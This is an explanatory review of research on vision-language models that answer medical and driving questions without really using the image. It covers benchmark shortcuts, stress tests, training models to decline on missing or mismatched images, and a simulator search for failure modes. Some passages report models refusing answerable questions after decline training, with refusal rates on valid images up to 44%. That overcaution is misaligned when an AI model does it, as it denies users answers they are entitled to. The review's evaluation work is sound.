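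The Qwen model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and options are worded, so a high score on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray. Nor does the result mean that the model knows more radiology than the radiologists, who had no practice with these patterns.

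### Why accuracy fell when a model was told to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when the prompt told it to guess. With that instruction, it was less accurate in 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, more accurate in five and equally accurate in two.

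The researchers propose that the two prompts lead models to answer differently. A model told that the image is missing answers cautiously from the obvious clues in the question, while one that proceeds as if it had an image invents one that fits the question, drawing on associations learned in training, including patterns specific to the benchmark. The researchers did not examine the model's internals, and they call this explanation inferential.

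A simpler possible explanation for part of the drop is that only the guessing prompt asked the model to write down the reason for its answer. A fairer comparison would ask for reasons in both conditions. Whatever the cause, designers who rely on the guessing prompt will miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

B-Clean, the study's method for filtering a benchmark, therefore has each model under comparison answer every question without the image and without being told that it is missing. The method then deletes every question that any model got right, and the models answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and deletes the questions that it can answer.

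With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the basic version of B-Clean kept 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The deleted questions, about three quarters of each benchmark, were not necessarily all faulty, because models can guess correctly by chance. If three models guessed at random on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would delete nearly half of a benchmark that had no textual clues.

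B-Clean keeps only questions that the models got wrong without the images, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score 0%. On MMMU-Pro the three models scored 67% to 73%, so they corrected most of their wrong answers when given the images. They scored 39% to 52% on MedXpertQA-MM but only 15% to 23% on MicroVQA, which is about what they would get by guessing again at random. They may have ignored the microscope images or failed to interpret them.

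### Stress tests at Microsoft

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran six stress tests on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Most of the questions came from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images and several possible answers. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the researchers removed or swapped the images. It leaves out DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly even with images.

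| Model | NEJM, image removed | JAMA, image removed | 175 NEJM questions that need the image, image removed | 40 NEJM questions, image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 66.3 → 37.7 | 83.3 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 → 65.0 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 61.7 → 37.7 | 76.7 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 → 66.5 | 80.5 → 78.4 | 58.9 → 33.7 | 71.7 → 37.5 |
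| GPT-4o | 66.9 → 37.3 | 69.9 → 68.9 | 46.3 → 3.4 | 36.7 → 41.7 |

Removing the images from all questions barely changed most models' scores on JAMA but lowered them by 9 to 30 points on NEJM. Differences between the benchmarks account for much of this gap. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text, and rated NEJM high in both reasoning and visual difficulty.

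For the next test, the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Without the image, GPT-5 still answered 66 (37.7%) correctly, compared with about 35 expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-4o got only 3.4% right because it usually refused to answer. Refusing violated the prompt's instruction to reply only with an option, but it was arguably the best response in the test.

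Gu and colleagues ran two further tests on the same 175 questions to find out where the models' clues came from. In one, they shuffled the answer options. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign that models rely on the position of the answers. With images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they say may be random variation. The changes amount to ten and eight questions, so the drop could be random too. The accuracy of o4-mini without images did not change.

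In the other test, they replaced wrong options with options from unrelated questions. With all four wrong options replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images dropped to 20.0%, exactly chance, and the other models that had been above chance scored between 17% and 20%. This is much stronger evidence that the clues were in the options. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, and a model may exploit the resemblance or recognise a set of options from its training. With images, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because a model that can see the picture can easily rule out unrelated diagnoses.

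The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5 could have chosen it to decline to answer when there was no image, but its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, as if it simply had one fewer wrong answer to consider. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini improved by more than 8 points, while o3 got slightly worse.

Gu and colleagues combine five of their tests into a robustness score, which should not be read as a measure of visual grounding. In the test that removes the image from all NEJM and JAMA questions, a model loses points when its accuracy drops, so a model that never used images would get full marks.

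### Whether models ignore images they have

For the image swap, Gu and colleagues picked 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended closely on the image. They kept the text the same but replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They conclude that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers.

The figures also show that GPT-5 used the new images. It had chosen the original answers 83.3% of the time. If it had ignored the new images, it would have kept those answers, and at most 16.7% of its answers could have matched the new solutions. But 51.7% matched, so it must have changed its answer to fit the new image in at least 35% of cases.

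The reason it failed on the others is less clear. The new images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The case description may still have pointed to the original diagnosis, in which case a doctor might also have hesitated. Many of these questions are available online, so a model may have remembered the published answer. That would fit GPT-4o's result, since it did poorly on the originals and slightly better after the swap. The share of answers that stayed with the original option would help separate these explanations, but it can't be worked out from accuracy alone. With only 40 questions, differences of a few points between models mean little.

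Small open models show more clearly that a model can ignore an image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) paired each question with its real image, a black image, a wrong image of a similar kind, and a wrong image of a very different kind. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong image might be another chest X-ray or a scanned document. An AI judge received a caption of the image the model had been given, and counted a mirage if the model answered as though that image supported the question.

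Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of the black images, 38% of the wrong images of the same kind and 24% of those of a different kind. When asked where the colon was most prominent in one of the black images, the model placed it in the upper right, an answer that cannot have come from the image. But the model does not ignore images altogether, since its mirage rate varied with the type of image and was lowest when the image showed something plainly unrelated.

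These rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample of responses agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts, and the judge missed few real mirages. Larger Qwen models did better. Their combined rate for the three kinds of invalid image fell from 45% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 39% for the 32-billion one and 28% for the 72-billion one.

In some trials, the audit in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) hides the region of a valid image that is relevant to the question. It found that medical VLMs often rely on what the name of a finding leads them to expect, and that text-only models can match multimodal ones in accuracy. But only models that used the image reached the level of radiologists. Medical VLMs differ in how much they use images, and a single benchmark score does not show this difference.

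More recent models still seem weaker on images than on text. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* covers 24 exams with restricted access, so the questions are less likely to have been in the models' training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% on the first part and 98.4% on the second. Both students and models did worse on questions with images, but the drop was disproportionately larger for models. The models may be misreading the images, ignoring them, or both.

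Written explanations do not reliably show whether a model used the image. In their sixth stress test, Gu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers then read the explanations and found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features that the image did not contain. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and based its later steps on the mistake. Some explanations described the image region by region without getting closer to the right answer.

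The audit's examples illustrate these problems but do not show how common they are. In some examples, GPT-5 explained its answer only when the researchers asked afterwards, so the explanation could not have produced the answer. To find out whether reasoning written before an answer influences it, researchers need other tests in which they alter the reasoning.

### Why standard training permits mirages

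Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way VLMs learn. In standard training, a model receives an image *V* and a question *Q*, and it incurs a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the correct answer *A* shrinks. The lowest average penalty that any model can reach is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the image are known. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest is *H*(*A* | *Q*). The difference is

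*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about the answer the image adds to the question. When it is small, training rewards a model only slightly for using the image.

Suppose a training set asks whether X-rays show a rare disease, and the answer is "no" 95% of the time. A model that always gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average penalty of about 0.29 bits per question. A perfect reader of X-rays has a penalty of zero, so learning to read them can reduce the model's penalty by at most 0.29 bits. If half the answers were "yes", the reduction could be a full bit.

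This argument shows that models have only a weak incentive to read the image, not that they end up ignoring it. Training still favours a model that reads the image whenever doing so improves accuracy. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues tested, images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points.

Ahmed and colleagues also point out that the training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalizes a model for how it responds to one. They suppose that when the image is missing or mismatched, the model answers as if it had seen the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why invented findings lean towards disease. The researchers did not observe this substitution inside a model.

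One of their experiments does support the claim about the training data. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary questions with the correct images, its mirage rate on invalid images rose from 45% to 96%.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called TIDE. In the first stage, the small network that passes visual information to the language model learns to match each question with its own image rather than with others. In the second, the model sees every training question four times, once with the right image, once with a black image and once with each kind of wrong image. It learns to answer when it has the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

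The researchers applied TIDE in 15 training runs, starting from ten open models and repeating some with different random seeds. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate on invalid images fell in every run, from 45–88% before training to 3–18% after. On MMStar, a general benchmark for which the researchers built the invalid images differently, the rate fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy on valid images stayed at about 57%.

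Most of the improvement comes from the second stage. The first stage alone raised the mirage rate in 14 of the 15 runs, according to a judge given only the text of the responses. The researchers had proved that a related form of this stage rules out models that ignore the image, but training that form directly barely changed the mirage rate.

How widely a model learned to decline depended on which invalid images its training included. With only black images added to the ordinary training data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B stopped producing mirages for black images but still produced them for 92% of wrong images. Adding only wrong images of the same kind had a broader effect, cutting mirages for wrong images of a different kind from 25% to 5%, although the model still produced them for 62% of black images. Training on valid images with unanswerable questions left the overall mirage rate at 77%, while training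 on all four versions of each question brought it to 6%. Wrong images picked at random worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

This training also makes models refuse more questions about valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3% of them before training and 15% afterwards, averaged over four runs. The individual runs ranged from 4% to 25%, although they differed only in their random seed. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 3%, but the model refused to answer about 44% of valid images and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 36%. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and refusals of valid images after training by making the first word of a refusal more or less likely.

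Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program to block images that do not match the question. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such a filter reduced mirages as much as TIDE did, with a similar rate of wrongful refusals. The model trained with TIDE was correct on 45% of valid images, compared with 38% for the filter, because a filter can only discard answers, not improve them. On most of the other models, TIDE also left fewer mirages than the filter when both refused equally often.

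Asadi and colleagues favour checking, while the system is in use, for responses that stay the same when the input is altered or the image is missing. They report that this check, together with a comparison across different kinds of data, eliminated mirages in a system for reading heart scans without making its diagnoses less accurate. The individual models inside that system still produced mirages on their own.

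TIDE still works least well when the wrong image is of the same kind as the right one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 24% of these cases as though the image were valid, compared with 0.4% of cases with black images, and did worst on chest X-rays. Two human annotators also found these cases harder to judge, disagreeing about 46 of 140 responses, compared with 13 of 140 for black images. In a hospital, such an error could occur when two patients' X-rays get mixed up. If the question is only whether a lung has collapsed, the other patient's X-ray may contain nothing that reveals the mistake, and the software would have to compare patient identities to catch it.

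## Driving questions asked with altered or missing camera frames

Loss of a car's camera view is usually partial, as when fog, glare or dirt on the lens hides some of the road, or one of several cameras stops working. Researchers imitate these faults by altering camera frames, then ask a model the same questions again.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built the DriveBench benchmark. They took 200 moments from DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers about recorded drives, and tested 12 VLMs on them in 17 settings. One setting uses the clean frames, and fifteen use frames corrupted by software, for example with added fog, motion blur or some cameras blacked out. In the last setting, called text-only, every frame is black.

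The 19,200 frames show each moment from six camera views, each in one clean and 15 corrupted versions. Of the 20,498 question-answer pairs, 1,261 belong to the clean frames and the rest to the corrupted ones. Perception questions ask what an object is doing, prediction questions ask how the scene will develop, and planning questions ask what the car should do. Behaviour questions ask how the car itself will steer next and at what speed.

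GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives five models' scores with clean, corrupted and black frames, in that order.

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 / 35 / 36 | 51 / 50 / 49 | 76 / 75 / 73 | 45 / 44 / 50 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30 / 27 / 18 | 49 / 43 / 6 | 61 / 63 / 53 | 51 / 50 / 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 24 / 20 / 14 | 35 / 36 / 28 | 45 / 44 / 28 | 48 / 39 / 12 |
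| DriveLM (trained for driving) | 17 / 16 / 9 | 44 / 40 / 5 | 69 / 68 / 65 | 43 / 40 / 28 |
| Dolphins (trained for driving) | 10 / 11 / 11 | 33 / 30 / 40 | 53 / 54 / 61 | 9 / 8 / 12 |

Corruption barely lowered most model scores. But people's scores fell from 48 to 38 on perception and from 70 to 54 on behaviour, so the corruptions hid information that people rely on.

With black frames, GPT-4o kept about 96% of its clean-frame score on prediction and planning, a ratio much like the mirage score in medicine. Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-NeXT lost most of their score on some tasks, so Xie and colleagues' claim that scores with black frames were close to those with clean ones does not hold for every model. A large drop may be a good sign, because a model that declines to describe a black frame also gets a low grade.

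Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions shows the same split. On perception questions, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean frames and 59.5% with black ones, while Qwen2-VL-72B dropped from 60.0% to 23.5%. The behaviour questions are less informative because GPT-4o scored near chance even with clean frames, so its accuracy had little room to fall. It scored 25.5% with clean frames and 24.0% with black ones, where guessing among the four options gives 25%.

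### How skewed answers and lenient grading hid the problem

In DriveLM's original multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement, the correct answer is "going straight" about 78.6% of the time. A model that always gives this answer would get that score without using the images, and would beat a model that uses them and is right 75% of the time for every type of movement, including turns. If each of the four options were correct equally often, the first model would score 25% and the second would still score 75%.

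Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to balance the answers, but the text of many questions still contains clues because it names the camera that sees an object and the object's position in the image. The researchers also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer, taking this as a sign that the frame held enough information. If GPT-4o guessed some of those answers from the text, the selection would have kept questions that don't need the frame.

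Grading by a language model adds a second problem. In one of the study's grading schemes, the correct action earns at most 40 of 100 points, and the rest go to reasoning, confidence, safety awareness and clarity, so a fluent answer can score many points even if the action is wrong. The grade also depends on the information the grader is given. One response scored 86 when the grader's input included only the scheme, the reference answer and the response, 65 when the question was added, and 60 when a description of the object was added as well.

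In a scene with simulated water on the lens, the reference answer listed particular cars, a cyclist and a red light. Qwen2-VL replied that vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians were important, which is true of almost any street, and got 60 points. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with the reference, so they can reward a model for matching the reference's format. They put DriveLM well ahead of the other models, mostly because it had learned that format in training.

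Models can often detect that a frame is corrupted. When asked directly, Qwen2-VL-7B named the type of weather corruption 77% of the time. But the models usually answered as if the view were clear when the question didn't mention the corruption. Mentioning it, for example by referring to "the snowy day", made most models less accurate, and some replied that they couldn't tell what an object was doing. Such replies lower a model's score on the benchmark, although they may be the right response in a car.

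A model can also score well on damaged frames because its prompt supplies the missing information in another form. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports 96% accuracy under severe corruption for a competition system built on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The prompt included the dataset's annotations, which gave the type, position and distance of surrounding objects. A car on the road has no such annotations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model can interpret foggy images.

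### The same road in fog, rain and snow

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. The images are 248 ordinary frames from the driving dataset BDD100K, 200 from nuScenes, and 72 counterfactuals, which are a foggy, a rainy and a snowy version of each of 24 clear daytime scenes. A typical question is whether the driver should turn on the headlights. A program derived the correct answers from the datasets' existing labels.

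The researchers define the affirmation gap as a model's accuracy on questions where the correct answer is "yes" minus its accuracy on those where it is "no". A large positive gap means the model answers "yes" too readily, and a large negative gap means it answers "no" too readily. The table shows the results for the weather questions in percent, with the gap in percentage points. "Changed answer" is the share of pairs in which the model answered differently after the weather changed.

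| Model | Accuracy | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" | Affirmation gap | Changed answer | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | +29.5 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | −42.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | −7.0 | 32.6 | 44.2 |
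| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | +18.4 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | −6.2 | 34.2 | 73.4 |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same accuracy but would cause different problems in a car. SmolVLM misses 56% of the cases in which the answer is "yes", such as a need for headlights, and wrongly answers "yes" in 14% of the others. PaliGemma gets about a third of each kind wrong. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL are also almost equally accurate, but InternVL3 is biased towards "yes" and Qwen2.5-VL slightly towards "no".

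These leanings depend on the questions as well as the model. On BDD100K questions about junctions, SmolVLM's gap shrinks from −42.0 to −3.2 points, while Moondream's grows to +39.5.

The figures imply that about 45% of the weather questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always said "no" would score about 55%. On the nuScenes questions, which cover the positions of objects, their likely movements and the car's plans, only about a quarter of the answers are "yes". Always saying "no" would therefore score about 75%, more than every model tested except Qwen2.5-VL, one of the six, which scores 78.8% but gets only 51.3% of the "yes" cases right.

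All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this to a link between darkness and the answer "yes", since drivers need headlights at night. That may explain why Moondream scored 80% at night and 37% on clear days. But SmolVLM, which leans strongly towards "no", also did better at night, so darkness may just be easy to recognise.

The weather counterfactuals are hard to interpret because fog changes the correct answer only for some questions. It may require headlights, for instance, but it doesn't remove a traffic light from the junction. On average, the models changed their answer in 29% of pairs, which the researchers take as a sign of weak grounding. A perfect model would change its answer exactly as often as the correct answer changes, while a model that answered by coin toss would do so in half of all pairs. PaliGemma changed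 its answers most often but was less accurate than three of the other models. It would be clearer to count separately how often a model changes its answer when it should and how often it keeps its answer when it should.

Negation gives a more definite result, because adding "not" reverses the correct answer. A model that ignores the "not" repeats its earlier answer, so it is right only on the questions it first got wrong. Moondream was 60% accurate on the original questions, so if it ignored the "not" it would score about 40% on the negated ones, close to its actual 37%. LLaVA-OV would score 22% if it did the same, but it scored 44%, so it must be taking the negation into account to some extent.

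Qwen2.5-VL handled negated weather questions much better than the other models, but it scored only 57% on the nuScenes questions. When weather questions were reworded without changing their meaning, the models gave the same answer 79% to 87% of the time. On nuScenes they did so only 55% to 61% of the time, so their answers there were not robust to ordinary rewording either.

When given a blank image, the models often gave confident driving advice, much like the medical models that described missing scans. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, the explanations for wrong answers tended to include general safety advice or invented details, such as a wet road in a dry scene.

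### Errors of perception and errors of decision

A model may recommend the wrong action because it failed to see a pedestrian, or because it saw the pedestrian and drew the wrong conclusion. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, ask about both steps. Their 6,650 questions use front-camera images from three datasets and fall into three levels:

- **Object:** which object matters most for the decision, and what state a given object is in.
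- **Scene:** what the weather and light are like, and whether there are special factors such as roadworks.
- **Decision:** which action is best, and whether a proposed action is safe.

GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the 11 models in the main comparison. It scored 67% and 74% on the two object tasks, 93% on weather and light, 46% on special factors, and 57% and 52% on the decision tasks. Scene questions can have several correct options, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those on the other tasks.

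These averages alone do not show whether bad decisions follow from bad perception. Tang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlations between each model's results on the different tasks. Most lay between −0.2 and 0.2, so success on the perception tasks was a poor predictor of success on the decisions. This fits the idea that the models often decide without using what they have recognised. However, lucky guesses also weaken correlations. A more direct test would measure decisions only in scenes where the model answered the perception questions correctly.

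The benchmark also includes 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. Almost all models got both scenes right less often than their accuracy would predict if errors in the two scenes were unrelated. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time would be expected to get both right in about 36% of pairs. The shortfall would happen if a model gave the same answer to both scenes when a small difference between them required different actions. With so few pairs, it was clear for only a few models, such as Llama 11B and LLaVA 7B.

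Models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers sorted the errors in that reasoning into nine types. In two Qwen models, logical errors were the most common, followed by overlooked visual details and invented ones. Some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. One InternVL model with 38 billion parameters did worse than smaller versions, partly because it treated the scene questions as requiring an option from every category. A reader who saw only the score could easily mistake this misunderstanding of the task for poor vision.

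Tang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,500 examples to label such faults in bulk. Its labels matched the human ones exactly on 65% of test examples and were entirely wrong on 23%. The model can help spot common faults but isn't reliable enough to diagnose an individual failure.

### Answers that change between tries and over time

A driver's assistant should also give the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, a study by the German research centre DFKI and TU Delft, using 2,700 four-option questions written by people. The researchers asked each question four times with the relevant image and shuffled options, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right every time.

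GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.2% on a single try to 66.1% when it had to be right on all four. Much of this drop comes from lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 right on one try and *k* + (1 − *k*)/256 right on all four. GPT-4o's single-try score implies that *k* is about 68%, and guessing alone would lower its score to about that level. For CogVLM, an older open model, guessing would explain a fall from 53% to 38%, but its score fell to 29%. The remaining 9 points suggest that the order of the options, or chance variation between tries, also affected answers it partly knew.

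The researchers then withheld the relevant image. They showed the models five seconds of driving and asked about the scene 1 to 12 seconds after the clip ended. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 59% at one second to 32% at twelve, while that of LLaVA-Video, which is trained on video, fell from 54% to 43%. Some decline is unavoidable, because a car that will appear in ten seconds may not be visible yet. The change in ranking is more informative because it shows that a model that reads a single image well may be worse at judging how a scene will develop.

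Chang and colleagues also had a model describe the actual future frames, then trained a copy of it to produce the same descriptions from the past frames alone. This training, combined with step-by-step reasoning about the future, raised accuracy at twelve seconds from 38% to 44%.

### Artificial weather and unchanged answers

Artificial fog can hide different parts of a scene than real fog does. DriveBench blends a layer of random noise over the whole image. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a driver may still see the car ahead but not the junction beyond it. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted measure of how realistic artificial fog is. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated fog dataset, advises checking any result against real measurements.

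*ObsDriveBench* (2026) covers driving in fog, rain and snow with camera, lidar and radar data. Adding lidar and radar to the camera images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's spatial score by 4.5 points, but raised the spatial scores of two driving models, ReCogDrive and DriveLMM-o1, by less than 2 points. Extra sensors therefore help little unless the model can use their data.

Some newer tests alter the image so that the correct answer must change. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and Sánchez (2026) mirrored the image, so a correct "left" had to become "right". They used six VLMs as driving controllers, and none passed their tests for both speed and steering. A simple program that used only the image passed the mirror test exactly, so the images contained the necessary information. A controller that always chose "slow" scored better than one that followed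 the geometry of the scene, which shows that constant caution can be mistaken for good driving.

Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, remove the frames or camera views needed to answer a question, so the correct response changes from an answer to "cannot tell". A model passes only if it responds correctly in both cases, so one that always answers or always declines scores zero.

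In the main test of 2,830 such pairs, five open models still answered in 30% to 71% of the cases that lacked the necessary evidence. The best, Gemma-4-12B, passed 44% of pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B was right about an object's motion 83% of the time when it had enough frames, but it passed only 1% of the motion pairs because it almost always answered even when the frames could not show whether the object was moving.

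Training on similar pairs cut unsupported answers to below 2% for both Gemma and Qwen and raised the share of pairs they passed to over 80%, so the fault is not inherent in these models. But the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of missing evidence, and medical models that learned not to answer when shown a black image still gave descriptions when shown the wrong image. The training may therefore not help with glare or a dirty lens.

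### Stronger models and models trained for driving

Most of these results come from small or older models, and training for driving does not reliably help. In Hua, Gao and colleagues' *AutoTrust* (2024), the general models GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6 were more robust than four models trained for driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) offers a possible reason. A driving model trained only on written explanations can learn to produce the right words without linking them to what the image shows.

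In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested models including Alpamayo 1.5, a driving VLA from NVIDIA, on images with added glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions. Alpamayo's accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% on questions from French driving theory tests, but fell from 50% to between 44% and 47% on nuScenes questions about objects and their positions. This drop shows that Alpamayo does use the image. The theory questions are a poor test of image use because they also test knowledge of the rules.

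The same study found that a model's confidence may not indicate that its images are damaged. Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the nuScenes questions fell from 42% to 30%, but its confidence evidently did not fall with it, because the average gap between the two grew from 50 to 63 points. DriveFusionQA, a small model trained for driving, became slightly more accurate on damaged images, but its uncertainty became less useful for identifying wrong answers.

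Other driving models change their answers when images are missing. In examples from *CoVLM-Bench* (2026), a model trained on paired views from a car and a roadside camera correctly listed objects that only the roadside camera could see. When the researchers withheld or blanked the roadside image, the model returned an empty list.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2026 on a real car. Each had to steer a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a car park using camera frames, with up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past halfway. Astra probably made some use of the frames to finish, though it could also draw on its first attempt. The failures may not be due to poor vision, because the car could keep moving while a model was still processing.

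## Searching a driving simulator for combinations that make models fail

The driving tests described so far use conditions that researchers chose in advance, such as fog or a missing camera, so they don't test harmful combinations that nobody thought of. Slice-discovery programs such as Domino can find unexpected failures, but only among images already in a dataset. A simulator can supply new images, and a search program can use each result to choose the next scene to create.

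Chaudhary and colleagues' program Revelio searches for failure modes, which are sets of named concepts on which a model is often wrong. They released it in May 2026. *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models*, the paper on Revelio, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

### How Revelio builds and grades a scene

Revelio starts from 30 driving concepts that the researchers chose. Some put an object in front of the car, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a traffic cone or a chain barrier across the lane. Others set the weather, the traffic light, the simulated town or the distance of an object, where "near" means 2 to 4 metres ahead and "far" means 15 to 25 metres. Each concept can be present or absent, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets. Fixed rules discard the many impossible sets, such as those with rain under a clear sky.

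For each valid set, Revelio generates a scene description, and CARLA, an open driving simulator, renders it from the car's viewpoint. Details the set does not specify vary at random, so one set can produce many images.

The model receives one image and the same prompt each time. The prompt specifies that the car is travelling at 15 mph and that everything else is stationary, then lists three options. The model should make an emergency stop if something is in the lane within a few metres, slow down if a hazard is visible ahead but not immediately in the path, and continue if the road is clear.

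The correct answer for each scene is set by rules with a fixed order of priority. For example, an obstacle in the lane outranks a green light. The researchers checked the rules by simulating the models' chosen actions in 200 scenes. A car that continued towards an obstacle always hit it, and a car that only slowed down hit every near obstacle. Even full braking can't prevent contact with something 2 metres away, but it does the least harm of the three actions.

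### Choosing what to test next

For each combination of concepts *C*, Revelio generates *m* images and calculates *f̃*(*C*), the share that the model gets wrong. In the main experiments, *m* is 5 and the threshold is 60%, so a combination counts as a failure mode if the model gets at least three images wrong.

Revelio has two ways of choosing combinations. The first, beam search, begins with single concepts and keeps the five best candidates. It extends each of them with every compatible concept, tests the results and again keeps five, until the sets contain five concepts. Keeping only the candidates with the most failures could fill all five places with variants of one scene. The search therefore fills the places one at a time, each time taking the candidate with the highest score:

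score(*C*) = *f̃*(*C*) − λ · max *J*(*C*, *C*′)

The maximum is over the candidates *C*′ already selected for this round. *J* is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts two sets share divided by the number of distinct concepts in their union. The constant λ controls the size of the similarity penalty.

Suppose λ is 1 and the search has ranked {far barrier, green light} first. The model failed on four of five images of {far barrier, fog}, but this set and the first choice have one concept in common out of three in total, so it scores 0.8 − 1/3 ≈ 0.47. The model failed on only three of five images of {far debris, cyclist}, but this set shares nothing with the first choice, so it scores 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 and the search picks it second. If λ were 0.5, the search would pick {far barrier, fog} instead, because it would score about 0.63.

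Beam search extends only sets of concepts that already produce high failure rates, so it can miss failures caused by combining two concepts that are harmless separately. The second method uses half the budget on beam search, then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts a failure rate for every untested combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Thompson sampling then draws one random set of failure rates that is plausible under the Gaussian process, and Revelio tests the combination with the highest rate in that draw. A combination with a predicted rate of 40% and a wide margin of uncertainty will therefore sometimes be tested before one with 50% and a narrow margin. Revelio refits the Gaussian process after each test. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) earlier applied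 a related search to image classifiers.

Revelio's Gaussian process measures the similarity of two combinations by counting the concepts they share. Each concept then raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the scene, so the model can't represent two concepts that cause failures only when they appear together. The researchers also tried a more flexible measure that can represent such interactions, but only 5.5% of the driving combinations tested with it were failure modes, compared with 10.5% with the simpler measure. A search of 200 combinations may be too short to learn how concepts interact.

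### What the searches found

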